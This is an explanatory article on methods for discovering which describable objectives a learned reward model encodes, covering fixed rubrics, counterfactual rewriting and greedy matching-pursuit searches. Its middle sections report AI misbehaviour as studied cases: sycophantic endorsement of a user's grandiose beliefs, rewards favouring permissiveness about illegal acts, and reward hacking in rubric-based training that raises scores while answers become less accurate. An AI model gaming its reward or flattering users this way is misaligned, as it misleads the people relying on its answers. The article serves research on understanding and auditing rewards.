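# Inferring Which Objectives a Reward Encodes: Discovery Methods and Fixed Rubrics

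## What does it mean for a reward to encode objectives?

A reward function gives each output of an AI system a number, and training adjusts the system so that its outputs get higher numbers. For chatbots and other language models, the number often stands for something broad, such as helpfulness, and it often comes from another neural network whose criteria nobody wrote down. A developer can see that one answer scored 2.1 and another 0.4 without knowing whether the first scored higher because it was more accurate, longer or more flattering. Several research groups now try to identify which describable qualities of an answer raise the reward, and by how much.

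In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) trained a language model on a publicly available reward meant to promote helpfulness in conversation, then approximated that reward as a weighted combination of qualities described in plain English. In one run, specific and clear practical advice got a weight of 0.35, longer answers got 0.27, and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts got 0.08. Of these three, most people would call only the practical advice helpful.

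### How a reward trains a language model

Most rewards of this kind come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three stages. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives a prompt and response a single score and is usually adapted from a language model. In the last stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also train on rewards from programs that check a mathematical answer or run tests on code, but those programs apply a criterion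 that somebody has written down, which a learned reward lacks.

The people comparing responses supply choices, and the reward model has to supply scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, with r(x, y) as the score,

P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means winning about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

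Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the constant could even differ from one prompt to the next. Developers set the zero by convention. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the recipe to text, sets the reward's mean to 0 and its variance to 1 on the starting model's responses. The arbitrary zero does no harm in training, but it can make ratios of scores misleading. If one policy averages 2 and another averages 1, the first scores twice as high, but adding 10 to every score changes the averages to 12 and 11.

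A policy that chases the score alone can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In theory, the best policy under this rule multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

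Developers usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. The answers that successive checkpoints give to the same prompt form a response trajectory, in which a trait may visibly become stronger. For example, advice about a sore knee might grow from two sentences to five paragraphs.

### Objectives, and the claim about them

Chen and colleagues define an objective as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which they keep between 0 and 1 for simplicity. "Gives more detail" becomes an objective once there is a way to score any response for detail. In practice, the score comes from a judge, which is a language model that reads the objective's description, the prompt and the response and returns a number. Other studies use a judge to pick the better of two responses. An objective doesn't have to be something anyone intended or approves of,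 so the definition covers willingness to explain how to pick a lock as well as politeness.

The claim that a reward encodes objectives can then take a precise form:

r(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y)).

Here r is the reward model's score, r₁ to r_k are the objectives, k is small, and C is a simple function that combines them, such as a weighted sum. The claim is about how well the right-hand side predicts the left on some set of prompts and responses. It does not require the network to contain a separate part for each objective.

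Suppose the reward in the helpfulness example is a weighted sum, and two answers differ only in length, with the longer one scoring 0.9 on that objective and the shorter one 0.4. The longer answer's reward is higher by 0.27 × 0.5, or 0.135. To match it, the shorter answer would have to score almost 0.4 higher on specific practical advice, where the maximum score is 1. A developer who sees only the total cannot tell whether a higher reward came from length or from practical advice.

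Both restrictions, a small k and a simple C, are needed. With hundreds of objectives and a flexible enough C, an analyst could fit almost any reward, but a person couldn't interpret the result. There is some reason to expect that a short list can capture much of what a reward encodes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted people's choices between responses from a small set of describable differences, such as the use of emojis, with about four active in a typical pair. On average, their predictions achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. This is direct evidence about human choices but only indirect evidence about a reward model's scores, and it leaves a third of that improvement unexplained.

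### Intention, preference data, reward model and policy

When people speak loosely about what a reward is "for", they conflate what the designers intended, what the preference data favor, what the reward model scores highly and what the trained policy has learned. Any of these can differ from the others.

The designers of the helpfulness reward meant it to promote useful answers. But people choosing between two answers also respond to many other qualities, including confidence and polish. In the OpenAI study *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that "human preferences are not automatically human intent".

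Preference data can depart far from what a developer intends, as refusals show. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbot answers, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues that Anthropic gathered to train helpful and harmless assistants, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who wanted "helpfulness" and trained on LMArena votes would also be rewarding fewer refusals, whether or not they wanted that. Data can also contain no information about a trait, which would be true of refusals if the two responses in every pair either both refused or both complied.

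A reward model can exaggerate a pattern in its training data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets in which the preferred response was only slightly more likely to be the longer one. The reward models trained on them gave scores that correlated strongly with length, at 0.55 to 0.72. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation for two of the datasets but reduced accuracy. For the third, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so something other than the imbalance in length must have produced it.

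What the policy learns depends on the starting model as well as the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, for the idealised policy described above, weak optimisation changes how often a behaviour appears in proportion to the covariance between that behaviour and the reward among the starting model's own responses. If the starting model never helps with illegal acts, training has no such responses to amplify, even if the reward would score them highly. If it helps one time in five, and those responses score above average, training will make them more common. Real training only approximates this policy, and under strong optimisation a few responses with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the change.

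A trait of the finished policy may also have been present before the training, which is one reason Chen and colleagues examine a series of checkpoints instead of only the last one. The formula r ≈ C(r₁, …, r_k) describes the reward model, and a good fit does not establish what anyone intended or what the policy learned.

### Sycophancy and length

These gaps have affected products. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false or unwise. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts that when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model praised the idea.

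Shapira and colleagues looked for the corresponding incentive in public reward models. They took questions in which the user signals a false belief, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Since the correction scored higher on most prompts, a spot check could easily have missed the incentive.

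Length is the better-documented case. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy to answer general questions, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its reward rose. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with one that rewarded only length, up to a target. Simulated annotators preferred this policy's answers over the starting model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Length explained less of the gain on technical questions from StackExchange, where about half remained among answers of similar length.

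That work used a small model from 2023, and developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct solutions of about 170 words, padded correct solutions of about 480 words, and wrong solutions. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so heavily that a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it admitted uncertainty. So a bias found in one reward model may be reversed in the next, and each new reward needs its own examination.

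Reading a policy's outputs can reveal a trait as plain as length, but it works much less well for traits that nobody has thought to look for or that appear on few prompts. In HH-RLHF, about 9% of pairs differ in willingness to engage with violent or illegal requests, so someone who reads 50 pairs will see only four or five such cases, too few to reveal a moderate preference. Developers also tend to watch a fixed set of test prompts, which may never trigger the behaviour. Chen and colleagues add that people cannot keep track of subtle shifts across thousands of outputs, and one of their experiments supports this. Participants saw randomly chosen response trajectories and had to pick the objective behind the change from four descriptions. They were right 25.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

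### Two ways of finding the objectives

In a fixed-rubric analysis, researchers write a list of, say, fifteen objectives before they look at the reward. A judge then scores many responses on each objective, and a statistical fit estimates how much each one contributes to the reward. This procedure takes comparatively few resources, and using the same list on two rewards makes them easy to compare. However, the results depend on how well the researchers anticipated the relevant objectives. If the list omits "permissiveness about illegal acts", that objective gets no weight, however much it raises the reward.

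A discovery method generates its own candidate objectives from the reward or from the policy's behaviour. Obj-Disco, the method of Chen and colleagues, adds objectives one at a time, choosing each to account for the residual, the part of the reward that the objectives accepted so far do not predict. Sodhi and colleagues instead train a language model to write a whole set of grading criteria, and reward it when a judge using those criteria agrees with the reward model. The result looks like a rubric, but its criteria come from the search rather than being supplied beforehand. Because language models are good at producing plausible descriptions, a discovery method may propose an objective that plausibly describes what changed in a set of answers but did not raise the reward.

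## How does analysis with a fixed rubric work, and what can it miss?

Researchers can use a fixed rubric to estimate how much each of its objectives affects the reward. They can find the weights on the objectives that best reproduce the rewards of unmodified responses, or they can rewrite each response to have more or less of one quality and measure how much the reward changes.

### Scoring responses and fitting weights

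Papers on the subject usually call the listed objectives "attributes". Each attribute needs a description that a judge can apply consistently. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a criterion requiring that a poem avoid alliteration. The judge wrongly flagged the phrase "his heart", but gave the right verdicts once the description specified repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. As a further check, the criterion writers edit a response so that the correct verdict changes, then confirm that the judge's verdict changes too.

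With scores a₁ to a_m in hand, the analyst fits

r(x, y) ≈ b + w₁a₁(x, y) + … + w_m a_m(x, y),

choosing the constant b and the weights to make the squared errors as small as possible. It helps to standardise each attribute first, which means rescaling it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight w₁ is then the predicted change in reward when the first attribute rises by one standard deviation and the other attributes on the list stay the same. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in reward that the formula accounts for. When the data consist of choices between two responses, the analyst uses the differences in their attributes to predict the winner.

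Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of responses. Each model picked an overall winner and, in separate calls, picked the response with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and humour. These models were judges, not reward models, but the same fitting method works for both. The fitted weights predicted about 82% of the overall choices and differed between models. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, put more weight on empathy than on correctness.

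Even with 87 attributes, the formula got nearly a fifth of the choices wrong. An attribute may be missing, some attributes may matter only in combination, or the models may be inconsistent, and the accuracy figure alone can't distinguish these explanations. The attribute scores also depend on the judge. When two models disagreed about the overall winner, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 66% of the time about which had the more correct final answer. So a weight on "correctness" is a weight on one judge's assessment of correctness, and random errors in that assessment tend to make the attribute look less important than it is.

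### Rewriting responses along each attribute

Attributes rarely vary on their own. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which very negative responses also tend to have more typos and sloppier formatting. If an analyst compares the average reward of positive and negative responses, the difference includes the effect of the typos. Sentiment can then appear to have a large effect on the reward even if it has none. Adding typos to the list of attributes would fix this, but the analyst would have to think of it first. Rewriting responses avoids the problem, at least in principle, because it produces a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ only in sentiment.

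Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) made early use of rewriting to study reward models in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They used 15 attributes: avoidance of a direct answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. They asked GPT-4o which qualities might explain the scores in their test comparisons, grouped its suggestions, and combined them with attributes from earlier work. They therefore fixed the list before the measurement, but based it partly on the test data.

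Each test began with two responses to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scored higher. GPT-4o picked out the words in a response that were relevant to an attribute, then rewrote the response around those words to make the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute or the lower-scoring one better. Jiang and colleagues called the rewrite a counterfactual if it reversed the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it did not. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which rewriting along that attribute reverses the preference.

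The method found reversals in both directions for 69% of comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, 80% from the helpfulness part and 33% from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Two simpler rewriting methods never exceeded 26%. Differences in training also helped check whether the flip rates were meaningful, because only one of the three small reward models in the main tests had trained on the harmlessness data. On that data, it was most sensitive to harmlessness, avoidance of a direct answer, sensitivity and neutrality, and its ranking of the attributes differed from those of the other two.

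A flip rate is a rough measure, however. It depends on how far apart the two original scores were, so a rewrite can change the reward a lot without reversing a preference. GPT-4o was also instructed to make the response better or worse than the other one overall, as well as on the chosen attribute. Some of the effect attributed to "clarity" may therefore come from a general improvement.

Jiang and colleagues read the rewrites and found that GPT-4o often inserted "the hell" when it made a reply such as "What do you mean?" less appropriate. They collected 110 such cases, and the three small models preferred the ruder version 51 to 75% of the time. Two stronger models, with 8 billion parameters each, did so 30% and 15% of the time. A score for "appropriateness" would not have identified this phrase. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *RewardExplainer* that predefined attributes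 can be too coarse to describe what a reward model responds to, and that they reveal nothing about preferences outside the list.

Rewriting also has a technical weakness, because language models change things they were told to leave alone. Reber and colleagues had a model reverse the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF and then reverse it back. The rewards did not return to their original values, although they should have if only sentiment had changed. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever attribute it is rewriting. Comparing the rewards of an original and its rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of changing the sentiment and correcting typos.

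Their solution is to rewrite twice. For a response y that has the attribute, they take its rewrite without the attribute, y₀, and then rewrite that to put the attribute back, giving y₀₁. The estimate is the average of

r(x, y₀₁) − r(x, y₀).

Both versions have been through the proofreader, so its effect cancels out. This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and add to the reward separately from the attribute. Those conditions are plausible for typos and sentiment but less so for detail and length, because adding detail usually lengthens a response and removing it shortens the response.

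### Word lists and inherited values

Analysis with a list made in advance can still reveal something new. One recent example uses word lists that psychologists developed to study people. It builds on the method of *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which scored every possible single-token response to a prompt. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love". A reward model that the same developer built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data favoured "Freedom".

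Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They gave ten leading reward models, each built on Gemma or Llama, 54 versions of the question, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. They looked at how each model ranked words from two lists that human experts had coded. The first list had 263 words for agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). The second had 2,040 words for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

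On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the rankings reflect what a model favours and not just which words it scores highly in any context. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families favoured communion words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

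The second list gave more mixed results. Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher on positive questions, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing, so the difference is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in agency and communion narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and in a further test, even that many did not close the gap between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other two families. This supports the claim that part of what a reward model favours comes from the language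 model it was built on. The study does not establish how much agency or communion contributes to the reward for an ordinary answer of several paragraphs, because nearly all of its evidence concerns single words.

The study also illustrates why researchers use fixed lists. Its results are directly comparable because the same words and questions were applied to ten reward models and to copies of the researchers' own models saved every 1,000 steps. Others can apply the same lists to reward models released later. Two runs of an open-ended search may produce different descriptions, and it can be unclear whether the rewards differ or only the wording does.

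A short list also reduces the risk of finding patterns by chance. Christian and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.00125 for these comparisons, the usual 0.05 divided by 40. Under the same correction, a search through 1,000 candidate objectives would need a threshold of 0.00005, which a modest effect might not meet.

A fixed rubric also gives repeatable results. When Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights on separate halves of their data, the two sets agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. Weights from different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average, so the differences between judges were much larger than the noise in measuring them.

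Finally, some harms are important enough to measure every time. A developer worried about help with violent crime can add it to the rubric and get an estimate, even if the effect is small. An estimate close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, is evidence that the reward depends on it very little, if at all. If a discovery method doesn't report violent crime, the reward may not depend on it, or the method may never have tested for it.

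### What an incomplete list does to the fit

The main danger of a fixed list is that an omission need not make the fit look bad. Suppose that the true reward is

r = 0.6 × detail + 0.4 × permissiveness,

where both attributes are standardised and have a correlation of 0.5, so that more detailed answers also tend to be more permissive. An analyst has a perfect judge and unlimited data, but a rubric that lists only detail. The fitted weight on detail is its true weight plus whatever it picks up from permissiveness:

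0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The variance of the reward is 0.6² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76. The fitted formula accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of it, so R² is 0.64/0.76, or 0.84. The analysis has missed permissiveness and overstated the importance of detail by a third, even though most analysts would be pleased with that R².

If the two attributes were uncorrelated, the weight on detail would be correct and the fit would be visibly worse:

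| Correlation of detail and permissiveness | Fitted weight on detail | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The true reward gives permissiveness the same weight in every row. A missing objective is hardest to notice when it correlates with one on the list, because the listed objective takes the credit for it. (Here the correlation is positive and so are both weights. With a correlation of −0.5, the analyst would understate detail, at 0.4, and R² would drop to 0.57.)

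More data of the same kind won't help, because the correlation will still be there. Splitting the data in half won't help either, since a biased estimate can be very repeatable and both halves will give a weight of 0.8. In practice the judge also makes mistakes, so the analyst can easily attribute the missing 16% to them.

Data in which detail and permissiveness don't vary together can help reveal the problem. If the analyst applies the old formula to new prompts where the two are uncorrelated, its R² falls from 0.84 to 0.62. Rewriting a response to raise detail by one standard deviation without changing permissiveness will raise the reward by 0.6, not the predicted 0.8. Either result would suggest that the formula is missing something, but neither would identify it as permissiveness.

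The error matters most if someone later trains a policy with this reward. Training can produce answers that are permissive but not especially detailed, and those answers will receive a higher reward than the analyst's formula predicts.

### When the rubric is the reward

The rubrics discussed so far describe an existing reward. Developers also use rubrics as rewards, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Leaving permissiveness off an analyst's rubric makes the description wrong without changing the reward, but when a developer leaves accuracy off a rubric that serves as the reward, the policy has no direct incentive to be accurate.

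Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual method. Each prompt comes with a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria, and a judge decides whether the response meets each one. With c_j equal to 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

Alternatively, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for every prompt, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. It performed worse than the checklists written for each prompt. They attribute this to the generic list leaving out both what particular prompts require and the mistakes models commonly make.

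Rubric rewards can work well. Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on checklists written by experts, and the share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks. But both benchmarks use rubrics for grading, so they don't show whether someone without a checklist would prefer the new answers.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and found reward hacking, which means raising the reward while moving away from what the designers wanted. Some of it happened because a weak judge gave credit that stronger judges would refuse. A better judge reduced this considerably, but reward hacking persisted. In the medical run with the better judge, three frontier models compared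 the trained policy's answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading against the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when grading without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

A possible reason is the makeup of the checklists. About 90% of their weight was on presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on absence-based criteria, which require a response to avoid something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the rubrics leave out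 important failures. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, because they did not add the missing criteria and retrain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. Suppose a medical checklist has ten equally weighted criteria. A response that fails to send the patient to hospital loses 0.1, but it can gain 0.2 by adding reminders to rest and drink water. If the criteria were grouped, and a group counted only when the response met every criterion in it, the reminders could not make up for a missing referral in the same group.

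The experiments kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the criteria were combined. Training with the ordinary weighted sum raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the original criteria raised the score on the physician-written criteria to 34.9, and having the judge give one overall rating raised it to 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length alone did not cause the drop.

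This is good evidence that aggregation matters, because the researchers changed little else. But one change recovered only about a third of the loss, and the other about two fifths. Missing criteria could explain some of the rest, and the same paper has evidence for this too. When the researchers edited answers to recommend an unnecessary high-risk test, the ordinary reward hardly changed, because no criterion forbade it. After they regrouped the rubric and added clauses describing such failures, the same edit lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

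The relative importance of the two causes probably varies by subject. In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, while also rewriting the criteria as groups recovered 7.5. In writing, quality rose under the ordinary weighted sum. It is also unclear how far to trust the graders, because without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model's science answers about 90% of the time and another preferred them about 1% of the time.

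## How can a greedy procedure explain a reward one objective at a time?

A greedy procedure searches directly for objectives that a fixed rubric might leave out. It first accepts the objective that explains the most of the reward, then repeatedly adds the one that best explains what remains, until the list is long enough or little is left unexplained. It is called greedy because it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead. An early choice can therefore turn out to be a mistake.

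### The residual

If the explanation has i objectives so far, the residual for a response is

e(x, y) = r(x, y) − C(r₁(x, y), …, r_i(x, y)).

For example, if the reward model scores an answer 1.8 and the accepted objectives predict 1.1, the residual is 0.7. A large residual, positive or negative, means that the accepted objectives predict the answer's reward poorly.

Chen and colleagues combine the residuals into a single measure called Obj-Error. They square each residual, average the squares over prompts and over the responses of every checkpoint, and take the square root. Squaring makes a residual of 0.6 count nine times as much as one of 0.2. The goal is to find the set of at most k objectives with the lowest Obj-Error, where the user chooses k.

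A simpler procedure ranks all the candidate objectives by how well each one predicts the reward alone, and keeps the top k. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, call this the Oblivious algorithm because it ignores how the candidates relate to each other. "More detail", "longer answers" and "more thorough explanations" might all predict a reward well, and for much the same reason. With k = 3, the Oblivious algorithm could select only these. After a procedure that uses residuals accepts "more detail", the other two drop down the ranking because the residual no longer contains most of what they would explain.

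### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang introduced matching pursuit to signal processing in 1993, as a way to write a signal, such as a sound, as a sum of a few waveforms from a large collection. Tropp (2004) points out in *Greed is Good* that statisticians already had a version of it, called projection pursuit regression. Chen and colleagues modeled Obj-Disco on matching pursuit, with the reward in place of the signal and objectives in place of waveforms.

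The method treats the reward and each candidate as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. To measure how well two vectors match, it takes their inner product: multiply the first entries together, then the second entries, and so on, and add up the results. Every candidate has length 1, meaning that its squared entries sum to 1, so that no candidate wins just by being on a larger scale. The steps are:

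1. Set the residual equal to the reward, and set every weight to zero.
2. Compute the inner product of the residual with each candidate, and choose the candidate for which it is largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Add that inner product to the chosen candidate's weight, and subtract the same multiple of the candidate from the residual.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of steps or when the residual is small enough.

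Suppose responses vary in three uncorrelated qualities: how detailed they are, how readily they answer instead of refusing, and how friendly they are. Each has mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is the sum of the first two, so as a vector it is (1, 1, 0). The inner product of two such vectors is a covariance, so the reward's variance is 1² + 1² = 2.

The procedure has three candidates. "More detail" is (1, 0, 0) and "fewer refusals" is (0, 1, 0). The third, "more engaging", is a vague blend of all three qualities, (0.6, 0.6, √0.28). The two true objectives each have an inner product of 1 with the reward, but the blend has one of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so matching pursuit picks the blend first.

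Subtracting 1.2 times the blend leaves a residual of (0.28, 0.28, −0.63). The −0.63 arises because the blend wrongly predicts that friendlier responses will earn more reward. The squared entries of the residual sum to 0.56, which is 28% of the original variance, so one vague objective has explained the other 72%.

In the second round, "more detail" and "fewer refusals" tie at 0.28. If the procedure picks "more detail", that objective gets a weight of 0.28, although its weight in the true reward is 1. The blend keeps its weight of 1.2.

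### Refitting the weights

Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, pointed out that plain matching pursuit revises a weight only when it chooses the same candidate again. So after any finite number of steps, its approximation is usually worse than the best one available from the candidates it has chosen. Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses candidates by the same rule but refits all the weights together by least squares after each addition.

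With the blend and "more detail" in the list, the refitted weights must leave a residual that has an inner product of zero with both. This gives two equations, one for each candidate:

w_blend + 0.6 w_detail = 1.2
0.6 w_blend + w_detail = 1.

The solution gives weights of about 0.94 to the blend and 0.44 to detail, leaving 22% of the variance unexplained. A third step adds "fewer refusals". The least-squares fit now reproduces the reward exactly by giving both true objectives a weight of 1 and the blend a weight of 0.

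| Candidate added | Weights without refitting (blend, detail, refusals) | Unexplained | Weights with refitting | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More engaging | 1.2, –, – | 28% | 1.2, –, – | 28% |
| More detail | 1.2, 0.28, – | 24% | 0.94, 0.44, – | 22% |
| Fewer refusals | 1.2, 0.28, 0.28 | 20% | 0, 1, 1 | 0% |

Without refitting, the procedure must keep returning to the same three candidates. Every third step cuts the blend's weight by 28%, so the weight approaches zero but never reaches it. The unexplained share first falls below 1% at step 17.

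An analyst who had set k = 2 would report that the reward favours engaging answers and, less strongly, detailed ones. That explanation accounts for 78% of the variance, but it gives the largest weight to engagement, which the reward does not contain, and omits refusals, even though two objectives could have explained the reward perfectly. It therefore helps to let the procedure select more objectives than wanted and then discard those whose weights fall to zero or close to it. With real judges, the blend's weight would end up near zero rather than exactly zero because the scores contain errors. Some of the fits in Chen and colleagues' case study did set the weights of accepted objectives to zero, and the published lists omit those objectives.

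Pati and colleagues tested both versions on signals, using a collection of 351 waveforms. For a signal made from exactly three of them, orthogonal matching pursuit finished in three steps, and the plain version needed about 20 times as much computation. On another signal, orthogonal matching pursuit took fewer steps than the plain version but needed three to eight times as much computation to reach the same error, because each step was more demanding. This disadvantage hardly matters for rewards, because having a language model score thousands of responses takes far more computation than refitting a handful of weights.

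### Choosing by correlation or by improvement in fit

Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the candidate most correlated with the residual, then refits. Forward regression, the standard version in statistics packages, refits with each candidate added in turn and keeps the one that gives the best fit. Chen and colleagues name matching pursuit as their inspiration, but they select the candidate that lowers Obj-Error the most, which is closer to forward regression.

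The two rules can disagree when a candidate overlaps heavily with the objectives already on the list. Its correlation with the residual is low because those objectives already cover most of it, but the small part they don't cover may account for much of the residual. We can add a fourth candidate to the example, "more conversational", at (0.45, 0.45, 0.77). It resembles the blend but contains more friendliness. After the blend is added, its inner product with the residual is −0.24, which is smaller in size than the 0.28 for "more detail", so orthogonal matching pursuit still adds "more detail".

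Forward regression instead adds "more conversational", because weights of about 3.4 on "more engaging" and −2.4 on "more conversational" cancel the friendliness and fit the reward perfectly. An analyst would conclude that the reward favours engaging answers and penalises conversational ones, and would miss both true objectives. This error can occur even when the residual is zero, but large weights of opposite sign on two similar objectives are a warning sign.

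### Why use a greedy procedure at all?

Trying every pair is easy with three candidates, but with 1,000 candidates and k = 5, there are about 8 trillion sets to compare. A greedy procedure evaluates fewer than 5,000 additions. No known algorithm efficiently finds the best k candidates in every case. The problem is NP-hard, which means that such an algorithm would also efficiently solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Natarajan gave a standard proof in 1995, and Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, adapted his construction to related versions of the problem. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, gave NP-hardness as their reason for settling for a greedy method.

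Basis pursuit is an alternative that is neither greedy nor exhaustive. It considers all the candidates together and finds the weighted sum with the smallest total of absolute weights among those that reproduce the signal exactly. In the three-candidate example it would give the right answer, since only one combination of the three reproduces the reward. Tropp reports that basis pursuit was more accurate in experiments, but that orthogonal matching pursuit is faster and simpler to implement.

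However, basis pursuit needs the full list of candidates at the start. No such list exists for objectives written in ordinary language, so Obj-Disco uses a language model to propose new candidates based on where the current explanation fails. This works only if the explanation is built in stages, and the model may never propose the best candidate. Pati and colleagues, like Tropp, allow for something similar with a weaker rule that lets the procedure accept any candidate whose match with the residual is at least a fixed fraction of the best match.

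### When the greedy choice is provably good

Tropp found a condition under which orthogonal matching pursuit recovers the true objectives and their weights when the reward is exactly a weighted sum of a few candidates. The condition is that when any other candidate is approximated as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the true objectives, the absolute values of the weights in that approximation add up to less than 1. If this holds, recovery succeeds whatever weights the true objectives have in the reward.

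The blend fails this test because its weights, 0.6 and 0.6, add up to 1.2. If the only outside candidate had been "more conversational", with weights of 0.45 and 0.45, the total would have been 0.9. The procedure would then have compared 0.9 against 1 in its first step and found both true objectives in two steps.

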